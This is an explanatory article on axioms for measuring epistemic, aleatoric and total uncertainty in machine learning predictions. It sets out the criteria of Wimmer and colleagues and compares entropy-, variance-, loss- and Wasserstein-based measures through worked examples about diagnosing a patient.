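# Axioms for measuring epistemic uncertainty: the criteria of Wimmer and colleagues and the measures that meet them

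## Two levels of uncertainty in a prediction

Uncertainty quantification is the branch of statistics and machine learning that measures how uncertain a prediction is. A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty (AU) comes from chance in the outcome itself, so it remains even when the predictor knows the true probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty (EU) comes from not knowing the true probabilities, usually because the predictor has too little data, and more data can reduce it. Total uncertainty (TU) is the uncertainty about the outcome from both sources.

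Machine learning researchers mostly measure these quantities with formulas from information theory, using mutual information to measure EU. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) set out six properties, or axioms, that measures of TU, AU and EU should have, and argued that mutual information lacks several of them. The axioms apply to predictors that output more than a single probability for each outcome, because a single probability cannot represent EU.

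### Chance and ignorance

Let Y be 1 if a patient has a certain disease and 0 if not, and let θ be the probability that Y = 1 given everything in the patient's record. Suppose large studies have established that exactly half of the people with this record are ill. The doctor then knows that θ = 0.5 but still cannot say whether this patient is ill, and all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. If the disease is new and nobody has counted cases, the doctor may also answer "50%", but only because there is no better estimate, and a few hundred case reports could change the answer to 5% or 90%.

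In their survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) make the same contrast with a coin and a Swahili word. A person may be equally unsure whether the coin will land heads or tails and whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but a dictionary settles the question about the word.

*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces the vocabulary to two notions of probability, as the stable frequency of an event and as a degree of belief. Writers on modelling and risk later used the same pair of terms to divide the uncertainty in a model's output, and machine learning adopted the terms from them.

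The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on what we hold fixed. Suppose a new blood test comes back positive for nearly all the ill patients with this record and negative for nearly all the healthy ones. Without the test, the even split looked like pure chance. The test removes most of that chance, but the doctor now needs data to learn how to read the results. Hüllermeier and Waegeman therefore treat AU and EU as relative to a setting: the available inputs, the possible outcomes, the family of candidate models and the population. From here on, the record is fixed, and θ is the probability given that record.

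Even in a fixed setting, EU has more than one cause. The family of candidate models may not contain the truth, or it may contain the truth but the data are too few to find it. The usual measures deal only with the shortage of data. Wimmer and colleagues set aside the risk of a wrong model family because it is hard to treat formally. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review chapter that compares how physicists and machine learning researchers use the term, likewise finds that machine learning researchers usually mean uncertainty about a model's parameters after training.

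### Why one probability is not enough

Most classifiers output one probability per outcome. For the patient, that might be 0.5 whether the disease is well studied or new. The statistician Ronald Fisher, whom Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote, called not knowing the chances and knowing them to be equal "two quite different states of knowledge". In *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification*, Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021) state formally that a learner that commits to one distribution has an EU of zero by construction, however little data it has seen.

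The source of the uncertainty matters when a decision can wait, as it often can. The doctor can refer the patient to a specialist, and a hospital can gather more cases before it relies on a model. The hospital would learn almost nothing about θ from another thousand cases of the well-studied disease, but a great deal from another thousand cases of the new one. Many Bayesians would say the source does not matter, at least when the doctor must decide now, because the expected loss from treating or not treating depends only on the probability that the patient is ill. Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept this for forced decisions.

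A first-order distribution assigns a probability to each possible outcome. With K outcomes, it is a list θ = (θ₁, …, θ_K) of non-negative numbers that sum to one, and the set of all such lists is the probability simplex. For K = 3, the simplex is a triangle whose corners are the distributions that make one outcome certain. For K = 2, it is a line segment, so one number between 0 and 1 is enough to specify the patient's distribution. To express EU, a predictor must indicate where on the simplex the true θ may lie.

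### Weights or sets

One way to do so is with a second-order distribution, Q, which is a probability distribution over first-order distributions. For the well-studied disease, Q is a Dirac measure, which puts all its probability on the single point θ = 0.5. For the new disease, a common choice is the uniform distribution on [0, 1]. A learner with some data has a Q between these two, with a peak that narrows as the learner sees more cases.

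Averaging over Q gives a single probability, θ̄, which is 0.5 for both diseases. This average loses the difference that Q records, so a measure of EU has to be computed from Q itself.

Second-order distributions come from several sources. The classical one is Bayesian inference. The learner starts with a prior distribution over models and reweights each model by how well it predicted the data. Each model implies a value of θ for the patient, so the posterior over models also gives a distribution over θ. If Q starts out uniform and the learner sees ten earlier patients with the same record, five of them ill, Q then peaks at 0.5 and its standard deviation falls from 0.29 to 0.14.

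The exact posterior cannot be computed in practice for large neural networks, so researchers often use an ensemble instead. They train several networks from different random starting weights and treat the networks' predictions as draws from Q. Training takes a lot of computation, so an ensemble typically has five to ten networks, and Wimmer and colleagues warn that so few draws will miss parts of Q.

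An option that needs less computation is a single network that outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family of distributions on the simplex (for K = 2, the beta distribution). However, it may perform worse. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, tested two networks of this type on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Both did worse than an ordinary single network at choosing which images to leave unclassified. They were also among the worst methods at recognising images from outside the training distribution, a task on which ensembles did well. A measure of EU cannot correct for a Q that misrepresents what the learner knows, whichever axioms the measure satisfies.

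The other representation, a credal set, is a set of first-order distributions considered possible, without weights to mark some as more likely than others. Many authors also require the set to be convex, meaning it contains every mixture of any two of its members. For the patient, the set might be the interval from 0.2 to 0.6. For the well-studied disease it is {0.5}, and for the new disease it is all of [0, 1].

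The main advantage of a credal set is that it can represent ignorance without spreading belief evenly. Spreading belief evenly over θ implies a 71% probability that θ², the chance that two unrelated patients with this record are both ill, is below one half. That is a fairly definite opinion to attribute to someone who knows nothing about θ. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point with the edge and volume of a cube. They also note a drawback of credal sets. A learner that starts with every possible prior in its set learns nothing, because updating each prior on the data leaves it with essentially the same set.

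### Entropy and how it splits

The standard measures apply to second-order distributions and start from Shannon entropy, which for an outcome Y with probabilities p(y) is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

with the convention that 0 log 0 = 0. The unit is the bit. For the patient, entropy is a function of θ alone, h(θ) = −θ log₂ θ − (1 − θ) log₂(1 − θ). It is 0 when θ is 0 or 1, about 0.47 when θ is 0.1, and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at θ = 0.5.

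If the learner knew θ, h(θ) would be a natural measure of AU, since only chance would be left. The learner has Q instead, so the standard approach measures AU by averaging h(θ) over Q. This average is the conditional entropy H(Y|Θ), where Θ is the unknown θ regarded as a random variable with distribution Q. For TU, the approach averages first and then takes the entropy of the average prediction θ̄, which gives h(θ̄) = H(Y).

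The gap between them has a meaning of its own. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(θ‖θ̄) = Σ θ_y log₂(θ_y/θ̄_y), measures how far one candidate θ lies from the average prediction. It is never negative. Averaging it over Q and splitting the logarithm gives

E[KL(θ‖θ̄)] = E[Σ θ_y log₂ θ_y] − Σ E[θ_y] log₂ θ̄_y.

The first term on the right is −H(Y|Θ). In the second term E[θ_y] equals θ̄_y, by the definition of the average, so that term, with its minus sign, is H(Y). The left-hand side is the mutual information between outcome and parameter, I(Y;Θ). Rearranged:

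H(Y) = H(Y|Θ) + I(Y;Θ), read as TU = AU + EU.

Mutual information is symmetric. It is how much learning θ would be expected to reduce uncertainty about whether the patient is ill, and also how much learning whether the patient is ill would be expected to reduce uncertainty about θ.

The formula entered machine learning through work on reducing uncertainty about θ. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) proposed that a learner request the label that is expected to reduce the entropy of the model's parameters the most. Computing this directly requires the entropy of a distribution over very many parameters, and a new posterior for every candidate example and every label it might have. Because mutual information is symmetric, they could use the entropies of the label instead, which require only one posterior. The rule picks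 examples on which the average prediction is uncertain but the individual models are confident, which can only happen if the models disagree. They used the rule to choose data, which doesn't require I(Y;Θ) to be the amount of EU in a prediction.

Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, interpreted the two terms as aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty for numerical outcomes, where an integral replaces the sum in the entropy. They reasoned that any uncertainty remaining when the network's weights are fixed cannot come from ignorance of the weights, so it is aleatoric. Subtracting its average from the total leaves the epistemic uncertainty. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, gave the same interpretation for classifiers.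 Their example was a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7, which should produce high entropy but low mutual information because the models make similar, uncertain predictions.

Experiments by Depeweg and colleagues gave evidence that the split was useful. They fitted a network to 750 points in three clusters, with noise that varied from place to place. Mutual information was high where data were scarce, whereas total entropy did not identify those regions. They then used each quantity to choose new data for 150 rounds and scored the resulting models by log-likelihood on test data, where higher is better. Choosing by mutual information gave the better score on this problem (−1.79 against −1.92) and led by more on a simulated system with complicated noise (1.18 against 0.57). On a third problem, where the two quantities rose and fell together, the scores were almost equal. Hofman, Sale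 and Hüllermeier (2025) report in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* that the entropy-based measures remain the most common in classification.

With an ensemble of M networks whose predictions are θ⁽¹⁾, …, θ⁽ᴹ⁾, the integrals over Q become plain averages:

TU = H((1/M) Σ θ⁽ᵐ⁾), AU = (1/M) Σ H(θ⁽ᵐ⁾), EU = TU − AU.

Suppose four networks all give the patient a probability of 0.5. TU and AU are then both 1 bit, and EU is 0. If two networks instead give 0.1 and two give 0.9, the average is still 0.5 and TU is still 1 bit, but each network's prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. AU is therefore 0.47 bits, and the remaining 0.53 bits are EU, which comes entirely from the disagreement between the networks.

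### A learner that knows nothing

Now go back to the new disease and the uniform belief on [0, 1]. The average prediction is 0.5, so TU is 1 bit, the most that two outcomes allow. AU is the average of h(θ) over the interval. The two halves of h contribute equally, which gives

AU = −2 ∫₀¹ θ log₂ θ dθ = 1/(2 ln 2) ≈ 0.72,

and EU is the remaining 0.28.

With data, the numbers move in the right direction. After ten patients with this record, five of them ill, EU is down to 0.06, and after a hundred with fifty ill it is below 0.01, while AU climbs towards 1 bit, its true value if θ is 0.5. But the starting AU of 0.72 looks too high to Wimmer and colleagues. The uniform Q expresses that the learner has no idea what θ is, and such a learner can say only that the true AU lies between 0 and 1 bit. One would expect nearly all of its uncertainty to count as epistemic, yet before it has seen any patients,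 almost three quarters counts as aleatoric under the standard measures. One can defend the 0.72 as an expectation: if θ were drawn evenly from [0, 1] and then revealed, 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the patient would remain on average. Wimmer and colleagues do not dispute this calculation, but they object that θ was not drawn from any distribution.

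## The six axioms and what each one demands

The objection to the 0.72 bits rests on a view of how a measure should behave when the learner knows nothing about θ. Wimmer and colleagues wrote that view down as an axiom, together with five others. They treat TU, AU and EU as functions that each take a second-order distribution Q and return a number, and they list properties that these functions "should naturally satisfy":

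- A0: TU, AU and EU are non-negative.
- A1: EU vanishes, meaning it equals zero, when Q is a Dirac measure.
- A2: EU and TU are maximal when Q is the uniform distribution.
- A3: EU(Q′) ≥ EU(Q) (weak version) or EU(Q′) > EU(Q) (strict version) whenever Q′ is a mean-preserving spread of Q, and likewise for TU.
- A4: AU(Q′) ≥ AU(Q) (weak version) or AU(Q′) > AU(Q) (strict version) whenever Q′ is a center-shift of Q, and likewise for TU.
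- A5: EU(Q′) = EU(Q) whenever Q′ is a spread-preserving location shift of Q.

The last three compare one second-order distribution with another, so their force depends on how one defines a spread and a shift.

### Certainty and ignorance (A0 to A2)

A0 excludes one natural candidate for EU, differential entropy, because it can be negative. Differential entropy is the counterpart of Shannon entropy for densities, and applying it to Q would measure how widely the learner's belief is spread over θ. If Q is uniform on an interval of width w, its differential entropy is log₂ w. That is 0 bits for the new disease and −1.32 bits if the doctor can narrow θ down to between 0.3 and 0.7, and it falls without limit as the interval shrinks. The ranking is sensible, but the scale is odd, with complete ignorance at zero and certainty at minus infinity.

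A1 requires EU to be zero when Q is a Dirac measure, as with the well-studied disease. This excludes any uncertainty measure computed from the average prediction θ̄ alone, unless it is zero everywhere. Such a measure gives each Q the same value as the Dirac measure at θ̄, and A1 sets that value to zero.

A2 requires EU to be maximal when Q is uniform, as it is for the new disease. Wimmer and colleagues cite Laplace's principle of indifference, that a person with no reason to prefer one possibility to another should treat them alike. Suppose a hospital measures EU by the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of Q. For the new disease that distance is 0.9. Now suppose another disease strikes either everybody with this record or nobody, and the doctor thinks both equally likely. Q then has half its probability on θ = 0 and half on θ = 1, and the distance is 1. The hospital's measure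 fails A2 because it gives more EU to the second disease. Wimmer and colleagues argue that the doctor undoubtedly knows more than nothing in the second case, having excluded every value of θ between 0 and 1. A2 does allow ties, so a measure may give other distributions the same maximal value as the uniform one.

### Spread (A3)

Let X be a θ drawn from Q, and X′ one drawn from Q′. Then Q′ is a mean-preserving spread of Q if X′ has the same distribution as X + Z, for some random Z with E[Z | X = x] = 0 at every x in the support of X. In other words, the spread scatters each candidate θ into values that still average to θ.

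An ensemble of ten networks might have five that give the patient a probability of 0.4 and five that give 0.6. If one of the networks at 0.4 moves down to 0 and the other four move up to 0.5, these five still average 0.4. If one of the networks at 0.6 moves up to 1 and the other four move down to 0.5, those five still average 0.6. After both changes, the ensemble has one network at 0, eight at 0.5 and one at 1, and it is a mean-preserving spread of the original ensemble.

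A3 requires that EU not fall. In this example, the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the predictions, falls from 0.2 to 0, so even the weak version of A3 excludes it as a measure of EU. Under A3, the gain in agreement among eight of the ten networks cannot outweigh the distance that the two outliers have moved. One could object that the networks now agree better than before, since those eight give the same answer.

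The strict version excludes more measures, including the range, which is the highest prediction minus the lowest. The range satisfies the weak version because a mean-preserving spread can never shrink it. The values that replace the highest prediction must average to it, so they can't all be lower. But if the predictions of four networks change from 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8 to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, they have spread out and the range is still 0.6, so the range fails the strict version. The strict version also conflicts with A2.

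### Shifts (A4 and A5)

Wimmer and colleagues call Q′ a spread-preserving location shift of Q if the two "differ only in their respective means". Their example is two uniform distributions, one from 0.3 to 0.7 and the other from 0.45 to 0.85. Both have a width of 0.4, which they take to mean that the two learners are equally well informed about θ. A5 then requires equal EU and so excludes measures that express the spread relative to the mean. The standard deviation is 0.115 for both distributions, but it is 23% of the mean for the first and 18% for the second.

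A center-shift is a location shift towards the centre of the simplex, the point where all outcomes are equally likely. In the original definition, the mean of Q′ must be closer to the centre than the mean of Q in L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. Moving the uniform distribution from 0.45–0.85 to 0.3–0.7 is a center-shift, because the mean goes from 0.65 to 0.5. The distribution is as wide as before, but whether the patient is ill is now harder to predict, so AU should go up. A4 excludes any score that treats a higher risk of illness as higher uncertainty. If a hospital used the average probability of illness as its measure of AU, the measure would fall from 0.65 to 0.5 in this example and violate even the weak version, which requires that AU not fall. A measure of AU that depended only on the width of Q would stay constant and fail only the strict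 version.

Every center-shift is also a location shift, so A4 and A5 both apply to it. When a learner's belief moves towards the center without changing shape, AU and TU should increase, or at least not decrease, and EU should stay the same.

A4 and A5 do not apply to every Q, because the shifted distribution has to remain on the simplex. The uniform distribution on [0.3, 0.7] can move by at most 0.3 in either direction. The uniform distribution on all of [0, 1] cannot move, so they do not constrain how a measure treats complete ignorance.

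### Repairs to the wording

Wimmer and colleagues published the axioms at the 2023 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, and the wording changed soon afterwards in two follow-up papers. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2023) is a preprint on variance-based measures, and *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) grew out of it. Both attribute the axioms to Wimmer and colleagues and keep the labels A0 to A5, but some of the conditions are stricter.

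In the new A1, EU is zero if and only if Q is a Dirac measure. The original required only that EU be zero when Q is a Dirac measure. Suppose a hospital measures EU by the share of networks that vote against the majority, and four networks give the patient probabilities of illness of 0.6, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9. All four vote "ill", so the measure is zero, even though the networks disagree about θ. The original A1 permits this, and even permits an EU that is zero for every Q. The new A1 rules out both.

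The change to A2 corrects a slip. The 2023 text places the uniform distribution on the set of all second-order distributions, which would add a third level of uncertainty. The later papers place it on the simplex. For two outcomes, this gives the uniform distribution on [0, 1], which Wimmer and colleagues had already used in their examples, so the intended meaning did not change.

The first definition of a mean-preserving spread allows Z to be zero everywhere, which makes every Q a spread of itself. The strict version of A3 would then require EU(Q) > EU(Q), which no measure can satisfy. The later definition therefore requires at least one component of Z to have positive variance. For the same reason, the definition of a location shift, X′ = X + z, now requires the constant z to be nonzero.

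The center-shift changed the most. The mean of Q′ now has to lie on the straight line between the old mean and the centre:

E[X′] = λ E[X] + (1 − λ)(1/K, …, 1/K), with 0 < λ < 1.

With two outcomes the difference is small. The old definition counted a move from a mean of 0.8 to a mean of 0.3 as a center-shift, because 0.3 is closer to 0.5 than 0.8 is, whereas the new one doesn't let the mean cross the centre. With three outcomes, the old definition could count a move that lowers uncertainty as a center-shift. Suppose a doctor knows that the probabilities of three diagnoses are 0.68, 0.16 and 0.16 for one patient, and 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for another. The L1 distance to the centre is 0.69 for the first patient and 0.67 for the second, so going from the first to the second was a center-shift, and A4 required AU not to fall. Yet the doctor can rule out one diagnosis for the second patient, and the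 entropy falls from 1.22 bits to 1 bit. Entropy always rises along a straight line towards the centre, because it is a concave function with its peak there.

Even the repaired A4 assumes that all outcomes matter equally. Sale and colleagues point out in the variance preprint that the centre "loses its meaning" as the point of greatest AU once the labels have different weights. One measure they consider equals the weighted sum Σ w_k θ_k(1 − θ_k) when θ is known. If there are three diagnoses and the first counts double, this sum is largest at the probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so a shift towards the even split can reduce the measured uncertainty.

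Even after these repairs, the weak versions exclude little. Let EU be 0 when Q is a Dirac measure and 1 for every other Q. This measure satisfies everything that A0, A1, A2, A5 and the weak A3 require of EU, but it would stay at 1 however many cases the hospital collected, until the doctor knew θ exactly. In their conference talk, Wimmer and colleagues said one of their guiding intuitions was that EU should go to zero as the data grow. But none of the axioms involves data, and A1 only fixes the value of EU when Q is a Dirac measure. The strict A3 excludes the two-valued measure, because spreading out any Q that is already uncertain would have to raise EU above 1.

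### Two additions (A6 and A7)

The variance preprint and the label-wise paper also add two axioms adapted from *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Bengs and colleagues, 2023), a paper on distance-based measures that has the same main title as the preprint. The distance-based paper lists nine criteria and numbers them differently. For instance, its A6 is the location-shift axiom, which is A5 in the other papers.

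A6 requires AU to be zero for every vertex mixture, whatever the weights on the vertices. A vertex mixture is a second-order distribution whose only possible θ are those that make one outcome certain. The disease that strikes either everybody with a given record or nobody is an example. AU should be zero here because none of the possible θ leaves anything to chance. The doctor is unsure whether the patient is ill only because the doctor doesn't know which θ is true, and a single case would settle that. A6 rules out the entropy of the average prediction as a measure of AU, since that entropy is 1 bit when the two vertices have equal weight.

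A7 is about dividing up the labels. Split the set of labels 𝒴 into two groups, 𝒴₁ and 𝒴₂, and let Q₁ and Q₂ be the parts of Q that concern the probabilities in each group. A7 requires

TU(Q) ≤ TU(Q₁) + TU(Q₂),

and the same for AU and EU. In the distance paper, Sale and colleagues had required this only of TU, and had added a further criterion that the two sides be equal when the groups are independent. The later papers left that criterion out.

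Mathematicians call this property subadditivity, and Sale and colleagues model it on a property of Shannon entropy. Harmanec (1999) gives a reason for it in *Measures of Uncertainty and Information*, a survey of measures for generalised forms of probability. Someone who breaks a problem into two parts may lose what they knew about how the parts depend on each other, so uncertainty about the parts should add up to at least the uncertainty about the whole. Harmanec is describing two separate questions about one system, such as whether a patient is ill and whether the patient smokes, whereas A7 divides the possible answers to one question. The reason still partly applies, because with the labels "ill" and "healthy", each probability determines the other, and treating the two separately counts the same uncertainty twice.

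Any measure that adds up one term per label satisfies A7 with equality. Squaring such a measure breaks the bound. Suppose the doctor knows that θ = 0.5 and each label contributes θ(1 − θ) = 0.25. The sum is 0.5 and its square is 0.25, which exceeds 0.125, the sum of the squares for the separate labels.

### Postulates and precedents

Researchers were using axioms to choose between uncertainty measures well before machine learning took up the question. Much of this work belongs to evidence theory, in which a learner can assign belief to a set of outcomes without dividing it among the members. Write m(A) for the share of belief on the set A and |A| for the number of outcomes in it. In 1992 Nikhil Pal, James Bezdek and Rohan Hemasinha criticised the existing measures of TU in this framework. A year later, Pal, Bezdek and Hemasinha (1993), in *Uncertainty Measures for Evidential Reasoning II*,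 proposed a set of "intuitively desirable axioms" and derived a unique function from them:

Σ m(A) log₂(|A| / m(A)).

This quantity equals Shannon entropy if all the belief is on single outcomes, and log₂ |A|, Hartley's measure, if all the belief is on one set A.

The axioms therefore determined the measure completely, but the result conflicts with another intuition. A learner with all its belief on the set {ill, healthy} is completely ignorant about the patient, and the formula gives it 1 bit. A learner with a quarter of its belief on "ill", a quarter on "healthy" and half on the pair gets 2 bits, the maximum for two outcomes. Anyone who finds A2 natural would want complete ignorance to get the highest value. The 2 bits also violate one of the five basic requirements in Harmanec's survey, that TU lie between 0 and the logarithm of the number of outcomes. Harmanec knew of only one proposed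 measure that met all five, the largest entropy of any probability distribution compatible with the learner's beliefs. It was an open question whether another existed.

In *Uncertainty Measures in Evidence Theory*, Pellegrini and Brunelli (2026) reviewed 65 measures, 43 of them from the last decade, and still found no consensus on which properties to require. Subadditivity is among the five most widely accepted properties, but some researchers deny that a measure needs it. Pellegrini and Brunelli also observe that one can often easily construct a numerical example on which a given measure looks counterintuitive, and that many of the 65 exist because someone found such an example for an earlier measure.

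Wimmer and colleagues use axioms more modestly than Pal, Bezdek and Hemasinha did, testing existing measures against A0 to A5 rather than deriving a new one. But their axioms, like the earlier ones, are postulates that appeal to intuition. They don't follow from a deeper principle, such as a rule for making good decisions, which is why some critics would rather start from a loss function. In the label-wise paper, even Sale and colleagues, who support the list, call A2 "not without controversy", particularly in statistics and decision theory.

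The distance paper openly departs from A2. Sale and colleagues argue that when each candidate θ makes one outcome certain, all the uncertainty is epistemic, and that EU should be greatest when the learner gives these candidates equal weight. As worded, this condition ranks only distributions without AU, so a measure could satisfy both it and A2. But they present it as a different view of where EU should peak, and keep the uniform distribution as the maximum for TU alone. Sale and Hüllermeier, two of the paper's four authors, also co-wrote the original A2.

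## The measures under test and how they are computed

The axioms restrict measures of EU without supplying one. Several formulas compete for second-order distributions, and software such as probly, by Hofman and colleagues, offers entropy-based, variance-based and distance-based scores side by side. The easiest way to see how the formulas differ is to apply them to the same beliefs about the patient:

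- uniform on [0, 1], for the new disease;
- half on θ = 0 and half on θ = 1, the vertex mixture for the disease that strikes everybody with this record or nobody;
- uniform on [0.3, 0.7];
- uniform on [0, 0.4], which is just as wide but makes the patient probably healthy.

### Uncertainty as unavoidable loss

Most of the measures come from one recipe. Suppose the doctor has to announce a probability of illness, θ̂, and pays a penalty once it is clear whether the patient is ill. Under squared loss, for example, the penalty is (θ̂ − Y)². In the label-wise paper, Sale and colleagues measure uncertainty by the loss that the doctor cannot avoid:

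- TU is the lowest expected loss the doctor can achieve knowing only Q.
- AU is the expected loss if the doctor learns θ before answering, averaged over Q.
- EU is the difference, which is how much the doctor would expect to save by learning θ.

For the new disease, the best prediction under squared loss is 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.25 whether or not the patient is ill. A doctor who learned θ would predict θ, with an expected loss of θ(1 − θ), which averages 1/6 over the interval. TU is therefore 0.25, AU is 0.167 and EU is 0.083.

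In general, let L(θ̂, θ) be the expected loss from announcing θ̂ when the true distribution is θ. Then

TU(Q) = min E[L(θ̂, θ)], AU(Q) = E[min L(θ̂, θ)],

where both minima are over θ̂ and both averages are over Q. The formulas simplify if the loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. The best answer to a known θ is then θ itself, and the loss that remains is H(θ) = L(θ, θ). For a fixed answer, L is a weighted average of the losses for the possible outcomes, with the entries of θ as weights. It is therefore linear in θ, and averaging it over Q has the same effect as replacing θ with θ̄. So TU is H(θ̄), AU is E[H(θ)], and

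EU(Q) = H(θ̄) − E[H(θ)] = E[G(θ)] − G(θ̄), with G = −H.

H is concave because it is the minimum of a family of linear functions, so G is convex. EU is therefore a Jensen gap, the average of a convex function minus its value at the average. If Q has two equally likely candidates, the gap is the vertical distance on a graph of G from the curve up to the midpoint of the straight line joining the candidates' two points. The choice of loss determines where the curve bends, and so which disagreements between candidates add most to EU.

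When the scoring rule is strictly proper, meaning that only a truthful report achieves the best expected score, statisticians call this gap the Bregman information. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) treats it as a generalised variance. Sale and colleagues first suggested the recipe as future work at the end of their variance preprint. A few months later, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2024) developed it for second-order distributions and credal sets in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules*.

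### Log loss, squared loss and zero-one loss

Log loss is −log₂ of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. For log loss, H is Shannon entropy, so the recipe gives the standard measures, with mutual information (MI) as the measure of EU.

For a Dirichlet distribution with parameters α₁, …, α_K that sum to α₀, *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (2018) gives MI in closed form:

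I(Y;Θ) = −Σ (α_k/α₀) [ln(α_k/α₀) − ψ(α_k + 1) + ψ(α₀ + 1)],

where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. The uniform distribution on [0, 1] has α₁ = α₂ = 1. Since ψ(3) − ψ(2) = 1/2, the formula gives ln 2 − 1/2 = 0.193 in natural-logarithm units, or 0.279 bits.

Squared loss has H(θ) = θ(1 − θ), so G(θ) = θ² − θ, and the Jensen gap is E[θ²] − θ̄², the variance of θ. Variance is defined only for numbers, so it can't be applied directly to three or more diagnoses. If the hospital coded them as 1, 2 and 3, being unsure between the first and the third would count as more uncertain than being unsure between the first and the second, only because of the coding. Sale and colleagues avoid this in the variance preprint by giving each label its own variable Y_k, which is 1 if label k occurs and 0 otherwise.

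The split then follows from the law of total variance, which divides the variance of any variable into the average variance that remains once something else is known and the variance of the resulting mean:

Var(Y_k) = E[Var(Y_k | Θ)] + Var(E[Y_k | Θ]).

Given Θ, label k occurs with probability Θ_k. The variable Y_k then has mean Θ_k and variance Θ_k(1 − Θ_k). Substituting these gives

Var(Y_k) = E[Θ_k(1 − Θ_k)] + Var(Θ_k).

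As a check, the left side is θ̄_k − θ̄_k² and the first term on the right is θ̄_k − E[Θ_k²], so the remainder is E[Θ_k²] − θ̄_k², which is Var(Θ_k). Summing over the labels gives TU = Σ Var(Y_k), AU = Σ E[Θ_k(1 − Θ_k)] and EU = Σ Var(Θ_k). With two outcomes, "ill" and "healthy" contribute equally, so EU is twice the variance of θ. The values for the patient here leave out the factor of two, which does not affect any comparison. Smith and Gal proposed the same measure of EU in 2018, without the axioms.

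Zero-one loss is 1 if the label with the highest announced probability turns out to be wrong and 0 if it is right. H(θ) is then 1 − max θ_k, the error rate of someone who knows θ and always picks the likeliest label. EU becomes

EU(Q) = E[max θ_k] − max θ̄_k,

the accuracy that the learner expects to lose by choosing one label for all the candidates θ instead of the best label for each. When Q is uniform on [0.3, 0.7], the doctor can do no better than guess, with an error rate of 0.5, whereas a doctor who knew θ would err 40% of the time on average. EU is 0.1. In their 2025 paper, Hofman and colleagues write that, as far as they know, nobody had used this measure of EU in machine learning before.

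All three losses have H = 0 when θ makes one outcome certain. AU is therefore zero for every vertex mixture, as A6 requires.

### Adding up labels

One can treat labels separately under log loss too. The label-wise entropy measure of Sale and colleagues replaces one question with K possible answers by K yes-or-no questions and adds up the MI of each:

EU(Q) = Σ (h(θ̄_k) − E[h(Θ_k)]),

where h is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome. With two labels, this is exactly twice the ordinary MI. With three or more, the two measures can rank beliefs differently. Suppose the doctor is sure that everyone with a certain record has the same one of three diseases. For one record the doctor's probabilities for the three diseases are 0.76, 0.12 and 0.12, and for another they are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Ordinary MI is higher for the first record (1.04 bits against 1), but label-wise entropy is higher for the second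 (2 bits against 1.85).

The separate terms can also suggest which classes need more data, which a single number for EU cannot do. Sale and colleagues trained an ensemble on images from whole-body scans of 1,014 people, some with melanoma, lung cancer or lymphoma. For one image, EU was negligible for melanoma but high for lung cancer and lymphoma. They suggest that a hospital could respond by asking an expert to label more cases of those two diseases. The image is only an illustration, and they did not test whether labelling those cases would have helped.

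### Distance to the nearest Dirac measure

In the distance paper, Sale and colleagues start from geometry instead of a loss. A learner with no EU has a Dirac measure for its Q, so they measure EU by how far Q is from the nearest Dirac measure. Their distance is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. If the target is a Dirac measure at q, all the probability must end up at q, so there is only one way to move it. The result is

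EU(Q) = ½ min E[Σ |θ_y − q_y|],

where the minimum is over all first-order distributions q. The sum, with the factor ½, is the share of probability that one would have to shift between outcomes to turn θ into q.

For two outcomes, this reduces to the smallest possible average of |θ − q|. The best q is the median of Q, so EU is the mean absolute deviation from the median. If Q is uniform over an interval of width w, EU is w/4. With more outcomes, the medians of the separate probabilities may not sum to one, so finding q requires numerical optimisation.

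For ensembles in the two-outcome case, *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sums the distances to the median instead of averaging them. This multiplies the value by the number of networks, but the ranking of patients stays the same as long as the ensemble has a fixed size.

The Wasserstein measure uses the absolute error in guessing θ. Applying the recipe to the absolute error in guessing Y, |θ̂ − Y|, gives a different measure. This error is not a proper scoring rule, because a doctor who knows that θ = 0.7 expects to lose 0.42 by announcing 0.7 but only 0.3 by announcing 1. The lowest expected loss is the smaller of θ and 1 − θ, just as under zero-one loss, so the recipe gives the zero-one measure of EU. With squared error, guessing θ and guessing Y both give the variance of θ.

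The distance paper also defines TU and AU as distances, but to other sets of reference distributions. For TU the reference distributions make one particular outcome certain, and for AU they are the vertex mixtures. TU then equals 1 − max θ̄_k and AU equals 1 − E[max θ_k], the same as under zero-one loss. But here EU is not TU minus AU. For the uniform distribution on [0, 0.4], TU is 0.2, AU is 0.2 and EU is 0.1, so AU and EU add up to more than TU.

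### Comparing candidates with each other

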